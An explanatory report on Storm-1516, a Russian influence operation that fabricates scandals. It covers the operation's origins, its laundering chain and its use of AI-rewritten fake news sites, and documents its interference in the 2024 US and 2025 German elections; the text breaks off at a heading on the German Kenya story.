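# Storm-1516's election interference campaigns, 2023–2026

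## How Storm-1516 works and what Bloomberg found

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's label for a Russian influence operation that has invented scandals about politicians and spread them online since August 2023. It works covertly to shape opinion in other countries and does not tamper with ballots or voting machines. Typically, a supposed witness in a short video, often showing forged documents, accuses a public figure of corruption, election fraud or sexual abuse. Websites posing as newspapers then repeat the charge. Ukraine's leaders have been the main target from the start, and since 2024 the operators have also targeted elections in the United States, several European countries and Armenia. A Bloomberg investigation published in late April 2026 counted more than 190 fabrications, some aimed at votes in at least seven countries. A fabrication is one invented story, however many videos, articles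 and posts carry it.

### Origins and name

Storm-1516 probably descends from the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg "troll factory" owned by Yevgeny Prigozhin, who also headed the Wagner mercenary group. By 2015 the agency had about 400 staff working two twelve-hour shifts, about 80 of them on American politics, according to US Senate figures cited in The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* (2026). Staff posed as worried Americans on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. In 2018 Special Counsel Robert Mueller indicted 13 Russians and three companies over the work. The agency collapsed in 2023, after Prigozhin led a mutiny against Russia's military leadership in June. He died in a plane crash that August, the month the first Storm-1516 fabrication appeared. Microsoft considers the operation a likely offshoot of the agency, according to DFRLab's *Uncovering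 the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026).

VIGINUM, the French state service that detects foreign digital interference, analysed 77 Storm-1516 operations up to 5 March 2025 and found that people from the circles of Prigozhin and the nationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin were involved. In November 2026, hackers published data from the computers of John Mark Dougan, a former Florida police officer living in Moscow. *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026), an investigation for the German newsroom Correctiv, uses the data to trace Dougan's work for the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a think tank that Dugin co-founded, back to 2021. Correctiv could check only samples of the data, but one person whose email appeared in it confirmed having sent that email to Dougan.

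The messages also show similar work from before Storm-1516 had a name. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026), published by the Russian exile outlet The Insider, reports that in May 2022 an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, working under cover at the think tank, asked Dougan to post two links on Telegram, and he did so at once. The links promoted a long-debunked story about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia. So at least some of the people and methods were in place before the troll factory collapsed.

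Researchers at Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub discovered the operation in autumn 2023. That December, the BBC worked with them to expose DC Weekly, one of the operation's websites. Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center soon named the operation Storm-1516. According to PolitiFact, Microsoft labels emerging threat groups with "Storm" and a four-digit number. Microsoft has reportedly called the operation Neva Flood since March 2025, but the old name remains in common use.

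Several related groups appear in the same stories. CopyCop, a network of fake news sites that Dougan runs, hosts many of Storm-1516's fabrications. The Foundation to Battle Injustice (R-FBI), a self-described human rights group that Prigozhin founded, publishes and spreads some of them under its own name. Matryoshka, which researchers also call Operation Overload or Storm-1679, is a separate Russian operation that floods platforms with clips falsely credited to real media. Its 2025 campaign drew only modest engagement compared with Storm-1516's, according to *New Kremlin-Linked Influence Campaign Targeting Moldovan Elections Draws 17 Million Views* (Maitland, Lee and Roache, 2025).

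### From witness to headline

Storm-1516 launders false stories by passing them through several seemingly independent outlets to hide their origin. First, a supposed whistleblower or citizen journalist appears in a video on a newly opened account. Websites that look independent then report the video as news. Finally, influencers, Russian émigrés and officials, contributors to state outlets such as RT, and sympathisers who may not know who made the story spread it further. Each step looks legitimate on its own, as The Ukrainian Week points out, and by the time an American or European reader sees the claim, its source is often hidden.

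VIGINUM found that the operators can open a burner account for the first video or pay someone who already has an account. They can then buy space in a foreign news outlet or use a site of their own. They amplify the stories mainly on X. Alliance4Europe, a group that monitors disinformation, lists pro-Russian influencers, anonymous "news" accounts and parody or fan accounts among the early spreaders there. The most prolific is Johnny Midnight, an anonymous account that has more than 630,000 followers and has spread almost 60 fabrications, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories*, a summary of Bloomberg's investigation.

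Some of these amplifiers may be contractors. In January 2026, accounts that normally distribute Storm-1516 stories promoted an infographic by Rybar, a pro-war Russian channel, about Russian drones. In *Storm-1516 influencer network routinely promotes Russian drones to the Western audience*, gnidaproject could not tell whether one office directs all of this activity or someone who manages part of the network works for several clients.

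The false claim that Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, spent $1.1 million on jewellery at Cartier in New York went through the whole chain. It began in autumn 2023 with an Instagram video in which a supposed former Cartier employee described the purchase. A forged receipt dated it to a day when Zelenska was in Canada. The story then ran in Nigeria as paid content that resembled press coverage at a glance. Next, DC Weekly, whose name suggests a Washington newspaper, presented it to American readers. For a short time the story accounted for 11 percent of online conversation about the Zelenskys, according to *The Russian Operation Using AI Fakes to Target Voters* (2026), an episode of Bloomberg's Big Take podcast.

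Eleven percent is a lot for a story that started on one unknown Instagram account. The figure measures discussion, though, so a post mocking the receipt presumably counted as much as one that took it seriously.

A second false report, in November 2023, claimed that associates of President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought two yachts for $75 million with money stolen from Western military aid. Brokers involved in selling the yachts denied it. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that DC Weekly helped to launder this story too, and that tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated it. JD Vance, then a senator and now vice president, repeated the claim in public while explaining why the United States should stop supporting Ukraine. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a member of the House, also shared it.

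The yacht story probably didn't change Vance's position, since he already opposed the aid. It gave him a vivid example to support that position, which seems to have been its purpose. Bloomberg reporter Stephanie Baker said on Big Take that the operators choose claims that "reinforce ideas people already want to believe."

Fourteen of the 77 operations up to March 2025 falsely claimed that Zelensky or people close to him had bought luxuries or property abroad, including a hotel in Courchevel, Sting's villa in Tuscany and a former residence of Joseph Goebbels. Some stories had sequels. In the first, from August 2023, a made-up Egyptian journalist claimed that Zelensky's mother-in-law had bought a $5 million property at an Egyptian resort. That December, the journalist's supposed brother accused Ukrainian intelligence of murdering the journalist. Egyptian newspapers printed the accusation, probably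 for money, and Egypt's interior ministry denied that the killing had happened.

By late 2025, a story could spread without first appearing on an obscure account. On 27 October, a Storm-1516 video appeared at 11:42 a.m. US Central Time on an X account that had carried the operation's content before. Another account posted it at 1:20 p.m., eleven more posts and reposts followed, and it reached a second platform at 3:03 p.m. Alethea, which sells monitoring of such campaigns, published this timeline as a case study. It also noted that while the claims were spreading, users asked two chatbots on X, Grok and Perplexity's, about them, and both chatbots cast doubt on the claims.

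In 2026 the operators added advertising. They pushed English-language fake sites to a worldwide audience on X and bought Facebook ads that led local readers to fake sites in their own language. *Disinformation update*, by gnidaproject, documented this for Hungary and Armenia.

### How the operators make the material

The witnesses in late 2023 were real people posing as whistleblowers. By early 2024, Storm-1516 was also using AI-generated characters and deepfakes, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT—it’s run by a Florida ex-cop* (2025). A deepfake is video or audio in which AI creates or replaces a person's face or voice. A face swap, for example, puts a different face on the person on camera and matches it to their movements.

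Storm-1516 continued to use hired actors. The Ukrainian Week reports that most of the filming takes place in St Petersburg, where a performer may play a "Hungarian citizen" or an "American veteran". Some clips use an AI-generated face, which presumably also makes the performer harder to trace. The operators can be careless about costumes. In October 2023 they released a video of a supposed Hamas fighter thanking Ukraine for weapons it had never sent. In July 2024, apparently the same man, in the same outfit and against the same background, threatened the Paris Olympics in another fake video.

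Storm-1516 uses forged documents to support its accusations. The false story that Zelenska had bought a Bugatti for €4.5 million came with a forged invoice that contained misspellings. Bugatti denied the sale. The accompanying video was also flawed, but it went viral anyway. Baker's signs of a fake video include a head that does not move with the body and lips that fall out of sync with the words. Big Take adds that AI fakes have become much harder to spot within a year, so a checklist of visual faults won't stay useful for long.

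Operators can also impersonate a news outlet instead of using a witness. One recent fake BBC report claimed that a stolen Cézanne had been spotted in Zelensky's office. Without any hacking, operators copy the broadcaster's logo and on-screen graphics and sometimes clone a reporter's voice. In *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands*, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, counted 906 fakes under the names of 163 real outlets between March 2023 and September 2026, according to Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026). That total covers three Kremlin-linked campaigns, so Storm-1516 accounts for only part of it.

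Storm-1516 also copies whole websites. In October 2026, a copy of Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian English-language news site, blamed Ukraine for a Russian strike on Kramatorsk. *A Russian disinformation campaign cloned Euromaidan Press to blame Ukraine* (Shandra, 2026) reported that researchers had tied the copy to Storm-1516 and that the real site had got it taken offline.

### What AI changed at DC Weekly

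Outsiders have been able to measure what AI contributes to the written side of the operation. To look real, a fake newspaper needs far more than its invented stories. A visitor who follows a link about yachts should also find sport, crime and politics coverage updated that day. DC Weekly laundered a little over a dozen invented narratives, and almost everything else on the site was filler from other outlets, published under the names of invented journalists.

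Wack and colleagues, three of them at Clemson, collected nearly every post on DC Weekly before its exposure and studied the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators copied other outlets' stories word for word, mostly from the American partisan site The Gateway Pundit and from RT, and replaced the original outlet's name with DC Weekly's. From that date the wording was original, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories other outlets had run the same day. One article from 20 September carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 language model had generated it.

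More such slips revealed parts of the instructions. One leftover note described an article as favouring Republicans and Trump "while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative light." Others showed that the model also scored news stories for importance. It gave a Fox News piece about alleged abuses at the US tax authority a 75, with a short explanation. The operators presumably used the scores to choose which stories to rewrite.

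The site switched to AI on a known day, so the researchers could compare its output before and after. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so the researchers cautiously used the busier months before that as the baseline.

For breadth of content, they fitted a topic model, which treats each article as a mixture of themes, and computed the entropy of the mixture:

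H(P) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of topic i in an article. H is zero when an article has a single topic and grows as the shares even out. With 28 topics, average H rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and it also rose for every other number of topics tested between 4 and 48. The paper calls the new average almost twice as high, but it is closer to one and a half times the old one. Because H is averaged over individual articles, the increase shows that the typical article mixed more themes. It doesn't show that the site as a whole covered a wider range of topics, but that is plausible, since AI let the operators draw on mainstream English-language outlets and translated Russian state media, where they had previously depended on a few partisan sites.

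The researchers also scored articles from June and October for particular subjects, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69, crime from 0.61 to 0.83 and international news from 0.70 to 0.83, while US domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, which could explain much of this, but the increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

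They then tested whether quality had suffered. In a preregistered survey, 880 American adults read DC Weekly articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after. Participants rated their agreement with the article's main thesis and the credibility of the site. Articles from both periods raised agreement well above the baseline. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and ratings of the site's credibility hardly changed (β = 0.012, P = 0.513).

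The researchers partly concede that other things may have changed at DC Weekly along with the software, which weakens the design. The sources certainly changed, so the survey compares AI rewrites of one set of outlets with straight copies from another. The finding is best read as showing that the rewrites were no worse than pasted Gateway Pundit and RT articles. That is good enough for a site whose articles serve mainly to make it look like a real news outlet. The output figure matters more because it bears on how easily the operators can replace a site after somebody exposes it. Within months of the BBC's report, several near-copies of DC Weekly were online.

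Euromaidan Press now puts the number of AI-enabled sites in the hundreds, including BostonTimes.org and LondonCrier.com. According to Bernhard, the leaked data include a simulation of the program Dougan wrote to mass-produce articles with AI. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) reports that the same leak confirms the Center for Geopolitical Expertise financed Dougan's activity.

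### Bloomberg's count

Stephanie Baker and the data journalist Priyanjana Bengani built Bloomberg's set of Storm-1516 stories by looking for recurring features, such as a pro-Kremlin angle, a supposed whistleblower or fake news site as the source, claims that nobody could verify, forged documents with spelling mistakes, and traces of AI editing in the video. They identified more than 190 fabrications dating back to August 2023. The approach is reasonable for an operation that works from a template, but it could include stories by a competent imitator and miss Storm-1516 stories that depart from the template.

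Meduza reports that more than 40 percent of the fabrications targeted Ukraine and about another third concerned elections in other countries. That is at least 76 stories about Ukraine and roughly 60 about elections elsewhere. Storm-1516 produced twice as much in the first quarter of 2026 as in the same quarter of 2025, and in late March and early April new material appeared almost every day. Several dozen items dealt with Hungary, which was about to vote, and more than 25 with Armenia. If Bloomberg's "items" are separate fabrications, these two countries must account for a large part of the stories about elections outside Ukraine.

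Other counts fit the acceleration fairly well. Clemson's researchers had found at least 52 narratives by 3 October 2024, and VIGINUM had found 77 by March 2025, both of which average about four a month. Growth from 77 to more than 190 by April 2026 averages about eight a month. The sets may not be strictly comparable, and totals depend heavily on what each group counts. NewsGuard logged only 24 false claims from Storm-1516 in all of 2025, though that was still more than the 15 it logged from RT and Sputnik combined.

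The Ukrainian Week gives a much larger number, writing that Microsoft recorded more than 1,000 AI-generated videos for the network in the first quarter of 2026 alone. This does not necessarily contradict Bloomberg's figure, since several videos can carry the same fabrication. But the magazine applies the 40 percent and one-third shares to these videos, while Meduza's summary applies them to Bloomberg's set of stories. The figures have probably been mixed up, so the count of 190 is safer to use.

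Bloomberg reported that Storm-1516 had targeted votes in at least seven countries, but the full list is unconfirmed. Meduza names five: the United States in 2024, Moldova and Germany in 2025, and Hungary and Armenia in 2026. It also mentions fabrications about France's president, Emmanuel Macron, but does not link them to a particular election. France is the most likely sixth. VIGINUM included the 2024 French snap election among the operation's targets. In *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine’s European Allies Funding its Defense*, Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026) also counted 30 false claims against France and Germany as the operators turned towards the countries that now pay for much of Ukraine's defence. Neither Meduza nor The Ukrainian Week names a seventh country.

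## The United States presidential election of 2024

Storm-1516's interference in the 2024 US election is better documented publicly than its interference in most other votes, because US officials publicly blamed Russia for several fabrications during the campaign. Donald Trump, the Republican candidate, first faced President Joe Biden and then, after Biden withdrew in July, Vice President Kamala Harris, who chose Minnesota governor Tim Walz as her running mate.

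### From Ukraine to the campaign

The stories about yachts and jewellery were already aimed at the United States, where Congress was deciding whether to keep paying for Ukraine's defence. *Russian influence operations intensified ahead of Election Day*, a PolitiFact review (Tuquero, 2024), quotes Darren Linvill, who co-directs Clemson's Media Forensics Hub. Linvill thinks the election material grew out of the existing effort to undermine Western support for the war. Trump had promised to end the war within 24 hours, so the election mattered a great deal to Russia.

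In April 2024, Storm-1516 used an AI-generated persona, "Olesya", who posed as a resident of Kyiv and falsely claimed to be part of an effort to help Biden, according to The Debrief.

After Biden left the race, the operators needed new material. Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024) describes a slow start, with the first Storm-1516 stories about Harris and Walz appearing in late August. One early video falsely showed Harris supporters attacking a supposed Trump rally attendee. It drew millions of views, and Microsoft believes the operators meant it to stir up racial and political tension.

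Matryoshka and another Russian operation, which Microsoft calls Ruza Flood, began targeting Harris at about the same time. Microsoft says it has seen Russian groups shift together to target the Democratic candidate in the last 90 days of three consecutive presidential campaigns, and it concludes that the Kremlin's top leadership directs them. The timing in 2024 is weak evidence for that, because any group working against the Democrats would have needed a new target once Biden withdrew. The repetition over three elections is stronger evidence, though separate groups with the same aim could probably produce it too.

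Clemson's count of at least 52 narratives stops at 3 October, before the Walz and voter-fraud stories, so it leaves out the busiest month of the campaign. Warren, Linvill and colleagues (2024), in *Writers of the Storm*, found that the activities of Storm-1516 and R-FBI match too closely to be explained by coincidence or shared aims. They believe the two belong to a common structure in which R-FBI maintains the distribution network, as Defense One (2024) reported. Defense One attributes the 52 stories to R-FBI, while Tuquero attributes them to Storm-1516. This difference matters little if Clemson is right about the common structure.

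### The hit-and-run claim against Harris

In early September, the operators released a false story that Harris had hit a 13-year-old girl with her car in San Francisco in June 2011 and driven away, leaving the girl unable to walk. A paid actor played the victim, "Alicia Brown", and said that a car had come the wrong way down a one-way street as she and her mother walked home from a *Pirates of the Caribbean* film. A voice-over listed injuries to her pelvis, ribs and spine, and 11 operations.

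To explain why no record of the crash existed, "Brown" claimed in the script that two men had come to the hospital and frightened her mother into silence. She said she was speaking out only now because her mother had died, which also meant that no other witness could be questioned.

The story first appeared on the website of KBSF-TV, a San Francisco television station that does not exist. *No proof Kamala Harris injured a person in 2011 car crash* (Tuquero and Czopek, 2024) traces the story's spread. Someone created the site's domain on 20 August and posted the story at around 6 a.m. on 2 September. It attracted little notice until the morning of 3 September, when Liz Churchill, an X user who describes herself as a conspiracy theorist, linked to it. Minutes later an account called miguelifornia shared the article and then the video, which drew more than 700,000 views. That account belongs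 to a network of pro-Trump meme-makers with whom Trump has interacted. Within two more hours a third account had posted the video, gaining 11,000 reposts and more than 1.8 million views.

CBS News' *Sham U.S. news site spreads false claims about Kamala Harris* reported that the story had more than 7 million total views on X. It also spread to Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and pro-Russian Telegram channels. TikTok told CBS that it had removed the video, while X sent an automatic reply that its press team was busy.

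Tuquero and Czopek published their refutation on 5 September, three days after the story appeared and about two days after it began to spread widely. San Francisco police had found no emergency call or report of a crash near that corner on or around the alleged date. The Federal Communications Commission's register of American television stations did not list KBSF. Because the story alleged a cover-up, they also searched news archives and obituaries for the woman and her mother, and found no mention of either. The spelling of the woman's first name also differed between the article and the video.

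The pictures were easier to check, since anyone could have traced at least some of them in minutes with a reverse image search. The photograph of a smashed windscreen came from a 2018 accident in Guam, which a local newspaper had covered. The X-ray of broken ribs came from a 2010 medical journal article about a rare bowel disease, and CBS noticed that it was dated 2004, seven years before the supposed crash. An X-ray of a pelvis came from a 2017 paper on children's fractures.

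Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, found no trace of AI in the face or the voice. He told CBS that people forget "you don't really need technology to lie," and he thought the operators had simply staged the interview.

By midday on 4 September the KBSF site had stopped responding. NewsGuard said it resembled the sites in John Mark Dougan's network, which then numbered more than 160. When CBS asked Dougan whether he had made this one, he replied, "I can't help what they imply." On 17 September Microsoft attributed the video to Storm-1516. Clint Watts, who runs Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center, told Fortune (2024) that people become more heated as an election approaches and tend to accept information from sources they don't know. Some of the Americans who shared the fakes were sincerely outraged by them.

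On 23 September, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, published *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024). In it, the agencies blamed Russian influence actors for staging the hit-and-run video and altering videos of Harris's speeches. Most of the update concerned AI. The agencies said that Russia had generated more AI content about the election than Iran or China, and that AI was helping to speed up foreign influence operations, though they had not seen it revolutionise them. They cited the hit-and-run video as an example of a cruder method.

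### The abuse claims against Walz

In October, false stories that Walz had sexually abused students while he was a schoolteacher reached millions of people. CBS News' *Russian disinformation groups promoting false claims about Gov. Tim Walz, experts say* distinguishes four claims, and Linvill tied at least two of them directly to Storm-1516.

Dougan started the abuse allegation against Walz on 5 October, when he appeared on a livestream for followers of QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a hidden ring of powerful child abusers. An anonymous man, "Rick", appeared with him and said that Walz had abused him in 2004, when "Rick" was an exchange student from Kazakhstan in Minnesota. The US State Department had no record of anyone from Kazakhstan attending local schools through the exchange programme between 2000 and 2020. Dougan then produced a visa and a certificate, but the birth date on the visa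 did not match the age "Rick" had given, and the certificate had the wrong logo. Linvill said Dougan's presence was "basically a neon sign" pointing to Russia, and probably a deliberate one.

Few people noticed the claims at first. On 12 October Matt Wallace, an X user whom CBS does not link to Russia, hinted without evidence at misconduct on school trips to China. The next day "Black Insurrectionist", a pro-Trump account with more than 300,000 followers, began posting what it said were emails from another former student.

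Swann (2024), in *How an X account twisted facts to push unsubstantiated Tim Walz abuse*, debunked the emails within four days. One screenshot showed a text cursor, as if somebody were still typing the message. The date format changed from email to email. The account also posted a recording of a message it had supposedly sent to the Harris campaign on 23 August, but the web form in the recording had a design the campaign introduced only in September. A story about Walz taking the student to an Indigo Girls concert closely resembled an anecdote that The New York Times had printed in August. School board minutes that supposedly recorded Walz's dismissal actually recorded a request for leave and a resignation.

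An American was behind at least part of this. Slodysko (2024), in *The 'Black Insurrectionist' was actually white. The deception did not stop there*, an Associated Press investigation, used an email address and a screen name to trace the account to Jason Palmer, a white man in upstate New York. Palmer first said he had sold the account in the spring. He later said he had helped make the Walz claims with "big people. National people", whom he would not name. Researchers have found no link between the account and Russia. Palmer's changing story leaves open who else contributed, but it is not evidence of a Russian partner.

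A four-minute video posted on X on 16 October did the most to make the rumour about Walz look credible. In it, a man introduced himself as Matthew Metro, a former student at Walz's school in Minnesota, and accused Walz of abusing him in 1997. The real Metro did attend the school, but when The Washington Post (2024) found him in Hawaii, he showed the paper his driving licence and said that he had never met Walz. The impostor also said that his parents were divorcing and that he had to hide his sexuality, whereas the real Metro's parents are still married and he was openly gay at school. Metro guessed that somebody had taken his details from old social media accounts.

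The account that posted the video was created in October 2023 and had mostly shared content about dogs. Hardly anyone saw the video for several hours, until a QAnon account reposted it. The repost received more than 5.4 million views in 22 hours before the account's owner deleted it. The Post published its interview on 21 October, five days after the video appeared. X eventually labelled the video as manipulated, but copies stayed online. The operators used almost the same script again in the 2026 midterms.

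Experts disagreed about how the operators had made the video. Wired's *Russian Propaganda Unit Appears to Be Behind Spread of False Tim Walz* (2024) ran it through several detection tools and concluded that AI had created it. Farid's team, and students of Siwei Lyu at the University at Buffalo, found no clear sign of AI generation. Farid attributed the distortions around the mouth to compression. Another specialist, Oren Etzioni, thought the footage was real but the audio was altered.

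The man in the video seems more likely to have been an actor than a deepfake of Metro, since a deepfake should have looked and sounded like Metro and this man did neither. The operators might still have used a face swap to hide the actor's identity, but Lyu's group found that unlikely.

On 19 October more than 100 of Dougan's websites simultaneously published a story that combined his livestream, the Black Insurrectionist posts and the Metro video. The accusations now seemed to come from several independent people. Alex Liberty, a researcher who follows Russian propaganda networks, told Wired that this was probably why similar accusations were made through different channels. Versions of the claims also appeared on MSN, Microsoft's news site. The podcaster Candace Owens devoted an episode to them, and it drew more than 630,000 views on YouTube.

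Most of the measured attention went to Black Insurrectionist. Its two dozen posts had over 33 million views, about six times as many as the main post of the Metro video. One person who read the whole thread would be counted many times, so the real gap in audience is surely smaller. Still, Google searches linking Walz to abuse also jumped on 13 October, when the account began its series, three days before the Metro video existed. The account also helped Dougan directly by posting a clip from the livestream, which gained more than 800,000 views. Storm-1516 thus supplied the opening accusation and the only named accuser, while an American account with its own forgeries did much to popularize the subject.

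On 22 October ODNI officials told reporters that Russia was responsible for false social media posts about Tim Walz. The agencies had examined the media files and found signs of manipulation consistent with earlier Russian work, according to ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024). Harris's campaign condemned the interference, Axios' *Russia was behind false social posts about Tim Walz* (2024) reported. Axios and the Associated Press both mentioned the Black Insurrectionist emails alongside the attribution, which gave the impression that Russia had forged those too. The Record, reporting on the same briefing, connected the attribution specifically to the video of the fake former student, which fits what researchers had found.

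### Torn ballots and a supposed Haitian voter

In the last two weeks before the election, the operators shifted from targeting the candidates to targeting the vote. On 24 October, a staged video purported to show a man opening postal ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up those for Trump and keeping those for Harris. Pennsylvania was among the most closely contested states.

Local officials and law enforcement exposed the video as fake within three hours, according to WHYY's *Russian actors made fake video depicting mail-in ballots for Trump being destroyed* (2024). Residents and a local police chief had reported it. The envelopes were too glossy and the wrong shade of green, and none had a voter's return address. Election workers in Pennsylvania also may not start processing postal ballots before 7 a.m. on Election Day. Jennifer Schorn, the district attorney, declined to explain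 exactly how her office had reached its conclusion, to avoid helping future forgers.

Bucks County's election board issued a bipartisan statement and passed the video to the FBI and state authorities (*Board of Elections Issues Bipartisan Statement on Fake Ballot Video*, 2024). More unusually, the local Republicans rejected the video, although it seemed to support their own side's suspicions. They had checked it with the Trump campaign's lawyers, according to Check Your Fact's *Video Showing Bucks County Election Worker Ripping Up Ballots Is Fake* (2024). America PAC, Elon Musk's pro-Trump fundraising group, also called it fake. The X user who had made the video popular deleted the post and shared other people's corrections.

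Linvill knew that user as an early spreader of several Storm-1516 stories, including the first one Clemson tracked, from August 2023. The performer was Black and had a foreign accent, which fit Clemson's earlier finding that Storm-1516 and R-FBI both hired West African actors to play Black Americans. Josephine Lukito, who studies Russian disinformation at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Associated Press that such casting exploits racism and existing talk of immigrants voting illegally.

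The next staged video came out on about 31 October and showed a man who said he was from Haiti and would vote for Harris several times in Georgia, using different driving licences. Georgia's secretary of state had refuted it by the following day. The X account AlphaFox shared it first. Its owner, a man in Massachusetts, told CNN that the pro-Kremlin propagandist Simeon Boikov had paid him $100 to post it and had paid him about ten times before. He had not checked whether any of it was true. Clemson's researchers had already identified Boikov as a prominent figure in Storm-1516's distribution network.

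The Bucks County and Georgia videos gained hundreds of thousands of views on X, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian influence network produces videos falsely depicting 2024 election fraud*.

### How quickly the government named Russia

On 25 October, the day after the Bucks County video appeared, ODNI, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect their elections, jointly blamed Russian actors for making and spreading it. In a second statement on 1 November, they did the same for the Georgia video and exposed another that falsely accused someone linked to the Democratic ticket of taking a bribe from an American entertainer.

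The government had taken three weeks to attribute the hit-and-run story and six days to attribute the Metro video. Linvill credited the agencies with a deliberate effort to identify Russian disinformation "quickly and directly". The subject matter must also have helped, because county officials knew what their own envelopes looked like, whereas the San Francisco police had to search 13-year-old records for a crash that never happened.

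The day before the vote, ODNI, the FBI and CISA called Russia "the most active threat" and warned that its fabrications could incite violence, including against election officials. They cited a fake interview about vote-rigging in Arizona, which the state's secretary of state had already refuted, and an article falsely claiming that officials across the swing states were planning fraud. On Election Day, a video falsely claimed that two Harris supporters had beaten up a Trump voter at a polling station in Wisconsin. Tuquero lists the video among the Storm-1516 stories.

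In these joint statements, the agencies attributed the bribe video, the Arizona interview and the swing-state article to "Russian influence actors" and did not mention Storm-1516. The link to Storm-1516 comes from Microsoft and from researchers such as Linvill, who relied on the material's style, its performers and the accounts that first spread it. The US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise that December.

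The fast replies may partly explain why the two fraud videos drew fewer views than the hit-and-run story, especially in Bucks County, where Republicans joined in. But the fraud videos also differed in content and had less time to spread before the vote, and nobody has measured how many people saw the corrections. Tuquero notes that such videos continued to do well on X even after federal agencies had exposed the tactics. X suspended several accounts that had shared Storm-1516 videos on Election Day, but did not confirm why.

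### The result and the question of influence

Trump won on 5 November with 312 electoral votes to Harris's 226. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said that malicious activity had not materially affected the security or integrity of election infrastructure. In October, the agencies had judged that foreign actors almost certainly could not change the outcome by manipulating election processes without detection. Both assessments covered how the election was run, not whether false stories changed voters' minds.

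Only expert opinion is available on whether the stories changed votes, as no survey or experiment compared voters who had seen them with similar voters who had not. Linvill thought Russian influence had played "only a marginal role", as one of a thousand factors in Trump's favour. Melanie Smith of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, said that nobody can tell whether such campaigns change how people vote, though they had muddied the information available to voters. View counts do not measure that effect, particularly as many of the accounts that spread the stories had audiences that already supported Trump.

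The last videos may have been meant more to prepare for a dispute over the result than to change votes. Bucks County's Republicans complained that the video of torn ballots would scare people away from voting by post. If it had done so among the Trump supporters most likely to believe it, Trump could have lost votes. Linvill interprets Russia's work in the final days as an attempt to create doubt about the result in case Trump lost, which became unnecessary when he won.

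The operators returned to their older subject, Ukraine, the day after the election. On 6 November, a new video falsely showed Ukrainians shooting and burning a dummy dressed as Trump, with a caption urging Trump to stop sending Ukrainians money.

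## Germany's federal election of February 2025

Germany's governing coalition collapsed on 6 November 2024, the day after the American election, and within two weeks Storm-1516's operators were registering fake German newspapers. The Social Democrats (SPD), Greens and Free Democrats (FDP) had disagreed over the budget, including how to pay for more aid to Ukraine. The collapse moved the next federal election from September 2025 to 23 February 2025.

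The Christian Democrats (CDU), who led the polls under Friedrich Merz, and the Greens wanted to keep arming Ukraine. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) opposed both military aid and sanctions against Russia, as Flannery notes in *Russian disinformation targets voting system and candidates in German elections* (2026). The *Country Report* (2025) by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) and partner groups says that Russia hoped for a friendlier government in Berlin that would buy its gas again, and that many Russian operations amplified the AfD's messages.

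### The fake newspapers

The newsroom Correctiv exposed the preparations on 23 January 2025, a month before the vote. *Influence operation exposed* (Hock, Bernhard and colleagues, 2025) listed 102 German-language domains and found that the operators had set up at least 99 sites in three waves since 19 November. The sites had names such as "Scheinwerfer" (Spotlight), "Widerhall" (Echo) and "Unabhängiger Nachrichtendienst" (Independent News Service).

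The reporters started from one false story about Kenyan immigration on a site called Presseneu. The site was still online, so they could examine its server, where they found two more sites built in the same way. They then worked with NewsGuard and the Gnida Project, an anonymous volunteer group, to search for other sites with the same registration pattern. The operators had paired random names with random addresses and used Gmail accounts of a similar form. Each account led to three sites. Darren Linvill of Clemson looked at some of the results and called them "clearly consistent" with Storm-1516.

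NewsGuard found that the articles came from right-wing outlets such as the magazine Compact, from the pro-Russian blog NachDenkSeiten and from RT's German service. The operators used AI to reword the same article separately for each site. Gnida Project noticed in *Storm-1516 operators are preparing for German election with new fake media network* that all the AI-written articles carried the same publication time, 9:00 a.m. UTC. None of the sites except Presseneu had the legal notice that German law requires, a visible mistake because German readers are used to finding it at the foot of a page.

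When Gnida Project published its list of 95 sites, it knew of only one, Presseneu, that had published a fabricated story. Most of the others were accumulating filler, as DC Weekly had, and a few were empty. One of them, nrtv, later published an article and video falsely claiming that the Green politicians Robert Habeck and Claudia Roth had helped Ukraine steal paintings worth €100 million from a Berlin museum.

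The operators hardly tried to hide where they hosted the sites, but the sites were still not easy to remove. SIM-Networks, a hosting company in Mannheim, told Correctiv that it would deal with such enquiries only with a court order or an instruction from prosecutors. Hostinger, a Lithuanian company, promised to investigate, and the American company Namecheap did not reply. By April most of the sites had stopped publishing or gone offline, according to *Hacking Democracy* (Šlerka, 2025).

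Reuters' *Russia-linked AI websites aim to dupe German voters, study finds* (2025) reported that NewsGuard and Correctiv had linked all 102 sites to John Mark Dougan. The technical methods matched those of Dougan's American sites, which is good evidence of a common operator, though Correctiv wrote only that the same network "may" be responsible. Dougan denied any connection to the Russian government.

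### How the Kenya story spread

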